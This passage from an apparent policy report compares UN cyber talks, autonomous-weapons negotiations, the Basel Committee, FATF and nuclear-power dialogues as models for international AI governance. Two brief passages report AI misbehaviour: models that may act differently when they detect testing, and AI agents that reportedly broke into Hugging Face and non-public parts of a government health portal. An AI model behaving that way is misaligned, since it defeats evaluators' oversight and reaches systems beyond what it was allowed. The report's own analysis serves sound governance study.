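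A second open-ended group followed, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. It adopted three annual progress reports and, in July 2025, a final report. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists a global directory of contact points among the group's results. The directory lists whom a government can call in another government when a serious cyber incident happens. The experts of 2015 had recommended such a directory, so even this modest step took years. An AI forum that wants an alert procedure should probably start with a similar directory.

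To reach consensus on the final report, governments gave up some useful measures. Many delegations were disappointed to lose a voluntary checklist for carrying out the norms, according to Digital Watch, a service that follows internet diplomacy. African and Arab states regretted the removal of dedicated discussions on international law. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) called the agreement a major achievement but raised serious concerns about the concessions made to reach it.

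The main result was a permanent body, so governments no longer have to negotiate a new group every few years. The General Assembly set up this "Global Mechanism" in December 2025. UNODA (2026) describes it as a single, state-led process that works in five-year cycles. It decides by consensus. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chairs it, and its first full meeting took place in New York in July 2026.

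Members also disagreed about whether appointments needed consensus. As chair, López wanted to appoint the leaders of two thematic working groups. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reported that Russia, China, Iran and Belarus argued that all member states should agree on the names, while the United States and the European Union backed her. She named officials from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and most delegations welcomed them. If every appointment had needed consensus, any member could have delayed the working groups without objecting to their subject. The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

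### Keeping outsiders out

Outsiders could apply to attend the open-ended groups, but only as observers. Organisations with consultative status at the UN, an accreditation that mostly goes to established NGOs, could get in fairly easily. Any other organisation could attend only if no member state objected. Governments agreed this rule as a compromise in April 2022 through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline.

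The rule immediately kept out 32 of the 86 organisations that applied under it, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. They included Microsoft, the research institute Chatham House and FIRST, the global association of incident response teams. Microsoft (2022) complained that a disproportionate number of those blocked came from industry.

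The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Russia blocked 27 of the organisations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7*, Ukraine objected to a few groups based in Russia, saying it considered them linked to the Russian government, but Russia at first gave no reasons for its objections. That December, Russia (2022) told the group that some supposedly independent experts were carrying out political orders.

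In July 2025 the member states nevertheless noted in their final report that they had engaged outsiders in a "systematic, sustained and substantive manner".

The permanent mechanism kept the rule, and the number of objections rose. In 2026, 92 organisations applied and states blocked 50 of them, or 54%, compared with 37% in 2022. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that were blocked, so they have a stake in the issue, but their description of the rule matches the official one. An objecting state must tell the chair that it objects but need not say why. The blocked organisation cannot appeal, and the chair can only try to change the state's mind, for up to three months.

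The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in July 2026 that Russia believes observers should be objective and says many applicants had published politicised assessments. Kommersant also noted that European states had rejected some Russian NGOs too. NAIIS (2026), a Russian association that was admitted, put the total number of applicants at only 70, which would make the share of blocked organisations even higher.

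These organisations were asking for limited access. Accredited observers may attend the main meetings and speak in sessions set aside for outsiders, and sometimes after the states have finished. Blocked organisations can still send written comments, hold events nearby and, if invited, take part in the thematic groups. Hakmeh and Kaspar argued that this kind of input usually comes too late to change a text. They also argued convincingly that excluding these organisations mainly hurts poorer countries, because rich governments can consult their own companies whenever they like.

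The problem comes from applying the consensus rule to the admission of observers, which lets any state veto them. This veto only protects a state from being watched and contradicted, whereas a veto over a text at least protects it from commitments it doesn't want. An AI forum could easily avoid the problem by admitting any qualified organisation unless a majority of members votes against it.

### Autonomous weapons

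The cyber groups were both closed and bound by consensus, so their record alone can't show which of these did more to weaken their texts. Talks on autonomous weapons help separate the two effects. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

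The treaty's parties also use a "group of governmental experts", but theirs is open to every party. Other states, the Red Cross and civil-society organisations may attend and speak as observers, though Russia has sometimes objected to their presence here too. Decisions still require consensus.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were easy to accept because they required no government to change what it was building. Later the group began working from a "rolling text", a single draft that the chair revised after each round of talks. By 2025 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the draft was becoming a sound basis for negotiations, according to the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the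 use of force*.

The experts finished their work in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a non-binding text that set out elements of a possible agreement. It says that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law. But much had been cut from the text by then. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed, including references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethics, and to whether the weapons' behaviour is predictable and explainable. The organisation blamed states including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had wanted flexibility on the exercise of human judgement.

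In November the treaty's parties met to decide what to do with the text. The conference takes place only every five years, and about 100 countries wanted it to start work on binding rules. Seven of them, including Austria and Panama, proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

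Russia slowed the conference further by objecting to the agenda. It wanted the European Union and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The conference had to cancel some formal meetings as a result, the Greek site InfoCom reported, and delegates then spent most of the last night arguing about a few words.

One of those words was "negotiate". Some delegations would not accept it, so the conference agreed that governments would "develop" an instrument over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will then recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant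 achievement". The UN Secretary-General, however, had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026.

### Closure or consensus?

A month before the conference, governments had discussed the same weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which can decide by majority vote. According to the Red Cross, 163 states supported a resolution there calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

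| Body | Open to | Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber expert groups | 15 to 25 states | Consensus | Four reports and two failures |
| Open-ended cyber groups | All UN members, some observers | Consensus | Reports that lost some practical content |
| Autonomous-weapons talks | 128 treaty parties, observers | Consensus | A weakened text; "develop", not "negotiate" |
| Assembly's disarmament committee | All UN members | Majority | 163 states call for negotiations |

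A few powerful governments could still weaken a text when the meetings were opened to more participants, but replacing consensus with a vote produced a stronger text within weeks. The consensus rule therefore seems to be the main cause of weak wording, at least on these subjects. The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly's resolution cannot bind anyone or create a protocol to the weapons treaty, which made it easy to vote for. Some of the 163 governments that supported it might have been more careful if it could have restricted their own armies.

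Openness did let the public learn more. Within days of the September meeting, campaigners could list the deleted provisions and name two of the states responsible. After the closed cyber talks collapsed in 2017, journalists had to rely on reports that Russia and China had objected, and the chair's government did not publish an explanation.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. That fairly describes the procedural objections, but consensus also keeps those states in the talks. Campaigners who lost patience with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the autonomous weapons talks, have twice worked outside it, and governments then agreed bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both bans have well over a hundred parties, but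 neither binds the United States, Russia or China.

For AI the choice would be even harder, because a majority vote for strict limits on frontier models would be as difficult to enforce as the Finnish–Norwegian statement. A text that both the United States and China accept would have weaker wording but might still achieve more. A forum could also try to combine the two by adopting what everyone accepts and publishing alongside it the stronger wording most members wanted, with the names of those who refused it.

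### Do states follow the cyber norms?

The best argument for accepting weak wording is that governments are more likely to keep promises they have agreed to, but the evidence for this is poor.

The experts, including one from Russia, agreed on a norm that states should not attack critical infrastructure. About six months later, in December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks on the Ukrainian grid, which Russia denies carrying out.

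In 2021 the experts wrote that malicious incidents involving states and others had increased in "scope, scale, severity and sophistication", and that harmful activity against critical infrastructure had become more serious. Experts from Russia, China and the United States all accepted those sentences, though the report doesn't name any offender.

CircleID's opinion article *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* is harsher, arguing that state behaviour has not meaningfully changed. Its main example is the large fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 while local authorities tolerated or protected them. The article treats a state's duty to stop such use of its territory as settled law. The experts were more cautious and kept it in their list of voluntary norms, which may be partly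 why nobody has enforced it.

The norms may still be useful. Cyber attacks might have grown even faster without them, and nobody can count the attacks that a government called off because it had agreed not to carry them out. The norms also make accusations easier, since a victim can quote a text that the attacker's own government accepted. But it is hard to point to a major attack that they clearly prevented.

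If governments regularly reported what they had done about each norm, outsiders could at least see which governments were making an effort. The voluntary checklist would have been a natural place to start, but governments dropped it from the final report in 2025 to reach consensus.

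## From shared understanding to common risk rules: the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force

Governments often ignore the cyber norms, which have no legal force. Agreements between financial regulators usually have no legal force either, yet most of the world has adopted some of them. Two government-only bodies wrote the best-known ones. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much risk banks may take. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) and the financing of terrorism.

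### The Basel Committee and the 8% rule

In June 1974, German regulators closed the bank Herstatt in the middle of the business day. Foreign banks had already paid it German marks and were still waiting for the dollars it owed them in return. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of a group of rich countries set up the Basel Committee so that their supervisors could work together, according to the committee's own history. The committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, and every member is a central bank or banking supervisor.

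Under its charter (2018), the Basel Committee decides by consensus, and its decisions have no legal force. But each member promises to write the Committee's standards into its domestic rules by an agreed date and to let the others review the result. Members must also send senior officials who can commit their institutions. A bank supervisor who agrees to a new rule can start imposing it at home, whereas a diplomat usually can't order an intelligence agency to follow a cyber norm the diplomat has agreed to.

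The committee's most important rules concern capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. If a bank makes $100 of loans with $95 of borrowed money and $5 of capital, it can lose up to $5 and still repay its lenders. Capital makes a bank safer, but it costs more than debt, so banks prefer to hold less of it.

In the early 1980s several Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts, and supervisors saw that the largest banks had too little capital for the risks they were taking. A country that raised its capital requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage. American regulators also wanted to protect their banks from Japanese competition, according to *From failure to failure* (Lall 2012). A common minimum requirement addressed both the shortage of capital and the concerns about competition.

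In July 1988, the committee agreed on a capital rule that required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their "risk-weighted" assets by the end of 1992. To calculate these, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects how likely the borrower is to default, and adds up the results. Here is an example for an invented bank with $1 billion of assets.

| Asset | Value | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value |
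|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $400 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home loans | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| Loans to companies | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $500 million |

The bank needs capital equal to 8% of $500 million, or $40 million. If it sold its government bonds and lent the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets would rise to $900 million and it would need $72 million in capital.

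By September 1993, according to the committee, its members' main international banks met the minimum. Almost every other country with internationally active banks also adopted the rule, though most had no part in writing it. Later Basel standards have spread even to countries whose small banks do no business abroad. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) attributes this to those countries' ties to the large financial centres.

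The rule was easy to check but also easy to exploit. A loan to a large, secure company had the same weight as a customer's overdraft, so a bank could replace such loans with overdrafts and take more risk for a higher return without adding any capital. It could also move company loans off its books, which reduced the capital it had to hold by $8 million for every $100 million moved. Lall notes that capital levels in the banking system rose sharply in the early 1990s but had begun to fall by the end of the decade.

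### Letting banks measure their own risk

The committee responded by publishing Basel II in June 2004. The new rules let the largest banks use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans were. Smaller banks, which couldn't afford such models, used standard weights linked to credit ratings.

Suppose the invented bank's model gives its company loans an average weight of 60%. Their risk-weighted value drops from $400 million to $240 million, and the capital the bank needs drops from $40 million to $27.2 million, although the loans haven't changed. The lower weight may be right, since the bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does, but the bank also saves money whenever its model makes a loan look safer.

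One of the committee's stated aims was to at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system, but Lall describes how its trial runs gave a different result. In an American trial, minimum requirements fell by an average of 15.5% for banks using the advanced models. In an international trial published in 2006, they fell by up to 26.7% for banks on the advanced approach and rose by 1.7% for banks on the standard one.

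The committee also cut the weights on securitised assets, bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. Its first draft gave the top-rated slices a weight of 20%, so a bank would have needed $1.6 million of capital for every $100 million it held. The final version lowered the weight to 7% for banks with advanced models, or $560,000 of capital. Securitised assets later caused some of the largest losses of the 2007–09 financial crisis.

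There had been warnings about models before then. The committee had allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks since the 1990s. These typically estimated a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, which is less than once a quarter. While the committee was drafting Basel II, the American bank Bankers Trust reported losses above its estimate on five days in a single quarter.

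The crisis showed how misleading the risk-weighted figures could be. Lall cites the economist Martin Hellwig, who pointed out that large banks had claimed capital ratios of 10% when their equity was only 2% of their total assets. Such a bank becomes insolvent if its assets lose just over 2% of their value. Basel II cannot be blamed for all of this, because some countries had barely begun to apply it and the older rules had already encouraged banks to move risks off their books.

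The committee kept internal models but put limits on them. Basel III, which it agreed in 2010, added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, without risk weights. In 2017 the committee added an "output floor", under which a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets can't go below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives the invented bank $500 million, its model can reduce this only to $362.5 million, so the bank needs at least $29 million of capital.

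### How banks influenced rules without a seat

Banks had no seat on the committee while it wrote Basel II, and its meetings were closed. Lall argues that the largest banks shaped the rules anyway, because they knew what the committee was planning before anyone else did. Their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), had close personal ties to the committee. Peter Cooke, who chaired the committee from 1977 to 1988, was one of the IIF's founders. William McDonough, who chaired it for nearly all of the work on Basel II, was a friend of the IIF's managing director. Before the negotiations started, the IIF set up a group to advise the committee on the draft.

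The history of the decision on internal models fits this argument well. The IIF was lobbying for them by November 1997. In September 1998, economists at the Bank of England presented a study that found significant obstacles to using them, and the committee's first consultation paper, in 1999, contained only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000, every member of the committee had come to support it.

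Smaller banks learned how far the committee's work had advanced when the second draft appeared in 2001. Small American and Japanese banks objected, as did the central banks of India and China, but large banks had already spent heavily on new systems and the committee was under pressure to finish. A vice-president of an association of small American banks recalled that by the time his members got involved, the approach was "already set in stone". All of these critics could send written comments, and did, but they had needed to know about the approach two years earlier.

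Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, studied archives from the same negotiations, interviewed participants, and reached a less gloomy conclusion. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but did not always get what they wanted, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. A company may, for example, welcome a strict rule that its competitors would find harder to meet. In his earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), he found that the success of lobbying campaigns depended heavily on whether other businesses were lobbying against them.

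In another study of Basel II, Goldbach counted the proposals that were accepted and rejected. By that count, international banks got 17 proposals into the framework and had 26 rejected, a success rate of about 40%, while American regulators got 18 in and had 18 rejected. This is evidence against the idea that the banks simply dictated the text. But the count gives every proposal equal weight, and winning on internal models may have mattered more to a large bank than all 26 defeats.

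The best evidence of how outside influence reaches closed negotiations comes from the leaked positions of individual regulators, which the trade publication Risk.net reported. In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) compared those positions with banks' comments on Basel II and III. They found that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its own country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks made no difference, even where those banks together had a larger share of the market. The link was strongest for regulators who had previously worked at large banks.

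Because the committee decides unanimously, such opposition affected its proposals. Haselmann and colleagues judged that members had weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 they studied. American and British regulators tended to resist rules that would hurt investment banks, and continental Europeans resisted higher capital requirements. In October 2015 a senior official at Germany's central bank publicly called output floors "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he said that one of Germany's aims was to have no output floor.

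Haselmann and colleagues did not find that regulators supported their largest banks most strongly where those banks mattered most to the economy. That pattern would be expected if regulators sided with large banks mainly for the legitimate reason that a large bank's failure could damage the whole economy. *Bank Lobbying*, a wider review by the economists Igan and Lambert (2019), also found the evidence on lobbying consistent with regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests.

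Companies excluded from the meetings can therefore still influence the result in at least two ways. They can talk to officials before drafting begins, and they can persuade their own government to argue for them. An AI forum would be especially exposed to the second, because there are only a few leading developers and their home governments would probably be members. The forum could at least require members to publish a list of their meetings with developers, and it could consult smaller companies and civil-society groups before drafting begins.

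Public attention also seems to help. After the crisis, the leaders of the G20 took charge of bank reform, and the committee's December 2009 proposals were much tougher than before. Lall argues that the banks regained their influence in 2010, when the details went back to the committee's technical groups. The IIF warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. The committee itself estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years, but its members still decided against much higher requirements.

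Lall's judgment that Basel III was a failure now looks too harsh. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a further buffer. Lall also wrote before the committee agreed on the output floor, which banks had good reason to oppose if their models produced low risk estimates.

The committee was slow to check whether its members kept their promises. Walter writes in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* that before the crisis, the major countries implicitly agreed not to look too closely at how each of them applied the rules. In 2012 the committee began publishing reviews in which members examine each other's regulations. By 2016 it had covered every member's rules on risk-based capital, and many members had improved theirs during the review. But in 2014 the reviewers graded the European Union's rules "materially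 non-compliant", and the EU kept some of the exemptions they had criticised.

### How FATF evaluates a country

FATF goes further by publicly listing countries that do badly. The G7 founded it in 1989 out of concern that drug money was threatening the banking system, according to GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. Competition was also a motive, as it was for the Basel accord. The political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that the United States had made money laundering a crime and didn't want its banks to lose business to countries that hadn't.

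FATF began with 16 members and had 39 by 2019. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. FATF had about 65 staff when CNAS (2022) described it, very few for such an influential organisation, so it relies on officials from member governments to carry out its reviews.

A review happens roughly once every ten years. The government first sends its laws and explains how they meet FATF's 40 recommendations, which cover matters such as checking the identity of bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. A team of experts from other countries and international organisations then checks this material against a handbook of nearly 200 pages and decides which areas need a closer look.

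Next, the team visits the country and meets officials and private businesses. It gives the country one of four ratings on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. It also assesses 11 outcomes meant to show whether the laws work in practice (listed in Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025, among others). The government can challenge the draft report before the members discuss it at a plenary (FATF's full meeting) and publish it.

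A country with too many failing ratings becomes a candidate for listing. If it doesn't make enough progress in the time it is given, the members put it on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and the "blacklist" is for those that aren't cooperating. For most of the lists' history, FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

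The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks may delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. Banks can face large fines for handling criminal money, and they often judge a customer's risk partly by country.

The Philippines went through all of this. In Morse's account, the country's grey-listing in 2010 had little effect at first, but lending by foreign banks fell steeply when FATF threatened a harsher listing. Companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad were among those who pressed for reform. The government made financing terrorism a separate crime in 2012 and left the list in 2013. FATF put the country back on the list in 2021 because of other weaknesses.

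### What listing changes

To test whether other countries respond in the same way, Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, compared listed and unlisted countries' cross-border banking over time and when they made terrorist financing a crime. She concluded that listing had led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and had significantly increased the number of countries with such laws.

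In her talk about a later book, she said that in 2009 about 20% of the countries FATF never went on to list had a strong law against terrorist financing, while none of the countries it did list had one. An unlisted country then had about a 25% chance of adopting such a law within 60 months, compared with nearly 100% for a listed country. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, acted more slowly than many listed countries.

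The gap is very large, but the two groups differed from the start. FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, and it tells each one what to fix before it can leave the list. The required fixes often included a strong law on terrorist financing. The figures are therefore good evidence that listing gets laws passed, but weaker evidence that governments passed them because they were losing business.

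Researchers disagree about how much business listed countries lose. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of lending by foreign banks, by about 14%. Case-Ruchala and Nance questioned this estimate in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (2021). When they later repeated the test, they found that the original analysis had covered only 10 of the 47 listed countries because of missing data. With all 47 included, the estimated drop was less than 3% and not statistically significant. They also found no sign of harm to foreign investment or World Bank aid.

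Two economists at the Inter-American Development Bank have since found a financial cost. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) focused on the period around the date of each listing, when a sudden effect should be easiest to see. Inflows of money fell by between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, with the drop concentrated in developing and emerging economies, and recovered only 40–70% of the loss after a country left the list. Data that average over many countries and years could hide a short, sharp fall in these economies, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

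The list could also work mainly because governments believe banks will leave listed countries. If a finance minister expects this, the country may change its laws whether or not the banks would have left.

### Laws on paper and harm to bystanders

Countries have adopted FATF's rules more fully than they have enforced them. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet in field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and rich countries were among the worst performers. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank also showed bankers helping clients hide about €180 billion from tax authorities.

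Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, so it is very hard to say whether FATF has reduced the amount. Morse said terrorist attacks tend to decrease after a country adopts a strong law, but she did not claim that the law caused the decrease. FATF's fifth round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether laws are effective, and it should produce more useful ratings if the reviewers can agree on what an effective law looks like.

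The rules have also hurt people who have nothing to do with crime. Some international banks stopped serving poor or small countries because the business was not worth the cost of the checks. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The chapter *Do Things Fall Apart* (2024) argues that the listing process is biased and falls hardest on developing countries. Bank safety rules can have similar side effects. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, found that rules large economies adopted after the financial crisis had unintentionally reduced bank finance for trade in weaker economies.

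In 2001 FATF told governments to make sure that terrorists could not misuse non-profit organisations, which it described as particularly vulnerable. Some banks then delayed charities' transfers or closed their accounts, and some governments used the standard to justify restricting groups that criticised them. FATF dropped the description in 2016, and in 2023 it told governments to limit their measures to the organisations at real risk. Campaigners say the problem continues. ECNL (2026) surveyed civil-society groups in the Balkans, central and eastern Europe and Central Asia, and gathered case studies involving laws on "foreign agents". Case studies from a campaigning organisation can show that abuse happens but not how common it is, and governments that want to silence their critics can usually find a justification other than the FATF standard.

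FATF consults outsiders by publishing some drafts for comment and holding a yearly forum with the private sector. Banks have long used these channels, and a few non-profit representatives have had places at the forum since 2016. None of these outsiders can vote on standards or listings. Charities had the same problem as the security researchers whom the Wassenaar states overlooked in 2013. In both cases, officials consulted the industry they meant to regulate and gave less thought to others whom the rules would affect.

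### Would the same methods work for AI?

The Basel Committee's members have the legal power to order a bank to raise more capital, and in many countries they can take away its licence. In AI, the European Union has legal powers over the developers of general-purpose models sold in its market. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, relies largely on voluntary agreements. Even if the public testing institutes agreed on a common risk-management framework, most of them would have no power to make a company follow it.

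The United States also lacks the motive it had in 1988 and 1989, when it wanted international banking rules partly because its own banks already faced strict rules at home and their foreign competitors did not. An American government that does not want to regulate its AI developers has no such disadvantage to correct. If it adopted strict rules at home, its developers might become the most vocal supporters of an international standard.

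Both bodies also had something definite to check, such as a capital ratio or the text of a law. Governments can measure the computation used to train an AI model, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. In most companies' safety frameworks, the developer chooses the tests, sets the limits and interprets the results. Basel II gave banks similar freedom with their own risk models. AI models add a further difficulty because they may behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

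An equivalent of the output floor would help. Public institutes could run a small set of standard tests on every frontier model. Any model that failed would need certain safeguards, whatever the developer's own tests had found. Developers could use their own methods to justify stronger safeguards, but not weaker ones.

Market penalties would be the hardest part to copy. FATF's lists seem to do most harm to countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them, and neither the United States nor China is in a similar position in AI. A company with a leading model could probably keep most of its customers after a bad safety rating. Large buyers such as governments could refuse to use its products, and insurers could charge it more. But they would first need a rating they trusted, and no intergovernmental AI forum publishes one.

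Peer review requires much less. The Basel Committee began its reviews without a blacklist, and they still led many members to correct their rules. Governments could start by sending experts from one country's institute to examine how another country checks its AI developers' frameworks, and publishing the findings. The G7's reporting scheme for AI developers currently resembles only the first stage of a FATF review, in which those under review describe themselves.

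## Talks between rival powers: nuclear-weapon states and the US–China AI dialogue

Peer review works when governments let foreign officials see how they supervise their companies. Rival powers seldom agree to that, so their talks usually have narrower aims and often include no one else.

### What rivals can gain and what they fear

Most importantly, each side becomes less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean. The US Navy sent aircraft toward the ship while Soviet warships were in the same sea. President Johnson used the four-year-old teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow to tell the Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

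AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could cause a similar scare. In 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wondered how Washington or Beijing would assure its rival that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents entered the rival's infrastructure.

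Talks can also give rivals a way to report accidents and a common vocabulary, without which a warning may be misunderstood. An accident report may help the country that receives it find the same fault in its own models.

Excluding outsiders, however, doesn't prevent the rival from learning from what is shared. An incident report could reveal what a model can do, how its developer detected the incident, and which networks were easy for the model to enter. President Trump expressed the fear of disclosure bluntly after the September 2026 summit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

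Each side also fears that the other wants talks in order to slow it down. When prominent Americans called for limits on AI in 2026, Trump described the fears behind those calls as a conspiracy to help China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed a similar warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as fearmongering meant to help the United States.

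The last fear is that talks legitimise the other side, or both sides at everyone else's expense. A government that negotiates with a rival over how to do something safely partly accepts that the rival is doing it. Countries excluded from the talks may object to that even more than the rivals do, as the nuclear powers have found.

### A glossary for five nuclear powers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty requires them to pursue disarmament, and most other members think they have been slow to do so. In September 2009 Britain brought the five together in London to discuss how to build confidence and verify disarmament. They have met on and off since, in what diplomats call the P5 process. Other countries and civil-society groups are not members.

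In 2011 the five nuclear-weapon states decided to write a glossary, and China took charge of the working group. The role suited China, which had published less about its nuclear forces than the Western three and disliked pressure to reveal more. It could lead work on definitions without disclosing how many warheads it had. Some terms also needed clarifying. For example, the Chinese term usually translated as "deterrence" can also cover pressing an opponent to do something, which English-speaking strategists call compellence. An American official could therefore think a Chinese official was describing a defensive policy when the Chinese official meant something broader.

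Experts from the five countries agreed on the terms and their definitions, many of which they could take from existing documents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary. They presented the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* in 2015, at the conference that reviews the treaty every five years. It has 227 terms, with versions in English, French, Russian and Chinese.

Most of the glossary's entries deal with fairly settled matters, such as nuclear materials, safeguards and treaty terms. It largely avoids the contested vocabulary of nuclear strategy, such as "strategic stability", which Russia and the United States have used for decades to mean different things. It covers much less than the English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand terms that American and Chinese scientists published in 2008 after unofficial talks. The scientists had an easier task because they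 could define a word without committing their governments to anything.

The main benefit of the official glossary was that it kept officials from all five countries meeting on a technical subject, including after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The 2015 review conference also gave them a deadline and an audience, but it ended without an agreed document. There is little sign that the definitions changed what any of the five did with its weapons.

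The leaders of the five issued a more ambitious joint statement on 3 January 2022. They affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. They also said that they did not target their nuclear weapons at one another or any other state, and that they wanted to avoid an arms race.

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days President Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert as a warning to the West. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to about 600 between the start of 2022 and the start of 2025. Other governments could at least quote the statement back at Moscow, which is also the main use of the UN cyber norms. The statement may have made Russian leaders a little more careful, but nobody outside the Kremlin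 can know.

Meanwhile, many countries without nuclear weapons had lost patience. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning the weapons. None of the five has joined it. A glossary was unlikely to satisfy governments that wanted disarmament, though this split was much older than the five's process.

The United States and China could easily draw up shared definitions for AI, but limiting them to uncontroversial terms would defeat the purpose. The two countries could agree fairly quickly on what "training computation" means. An alert channel, however, depends on terms they may well dispute, such as "incident", "loss of control" and "human involvement".

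### How two navies stopped running into each other

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better model for an alert channel. In the 1960s, the two countries' warships followed and crowded each other, and sometimes collided. On two successive days in May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

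The agreement covers specific acts. Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships or shine searchlights at the bridge of a ship under way. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that endanger shipping or aircraft. After an incident, each navy informs the other's naval attaché in its capital, and the two navies meet every year to review incidents.

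American officials reported a sharp drop in serious incidents afterwards. The agreement got an early test in October 1973, when the two fleets crowded into the Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war and avoided a serious collision. The navies kept using the channel in the early 1980s, although other contacts between the governments were breaking down.

The agreement seems to have worked for several reasons. A captain could tell whether a gun was pointing at his ship, so the two sides argued about facts that both could observe. Naval officers handled the complaints, and they understood the issues and had their own crews' safety at stake. Both governments knew who would receive a report. The two sides met every year, so an unanswered complaint would come up again, and regular practice mattered more than the agreement's wording.

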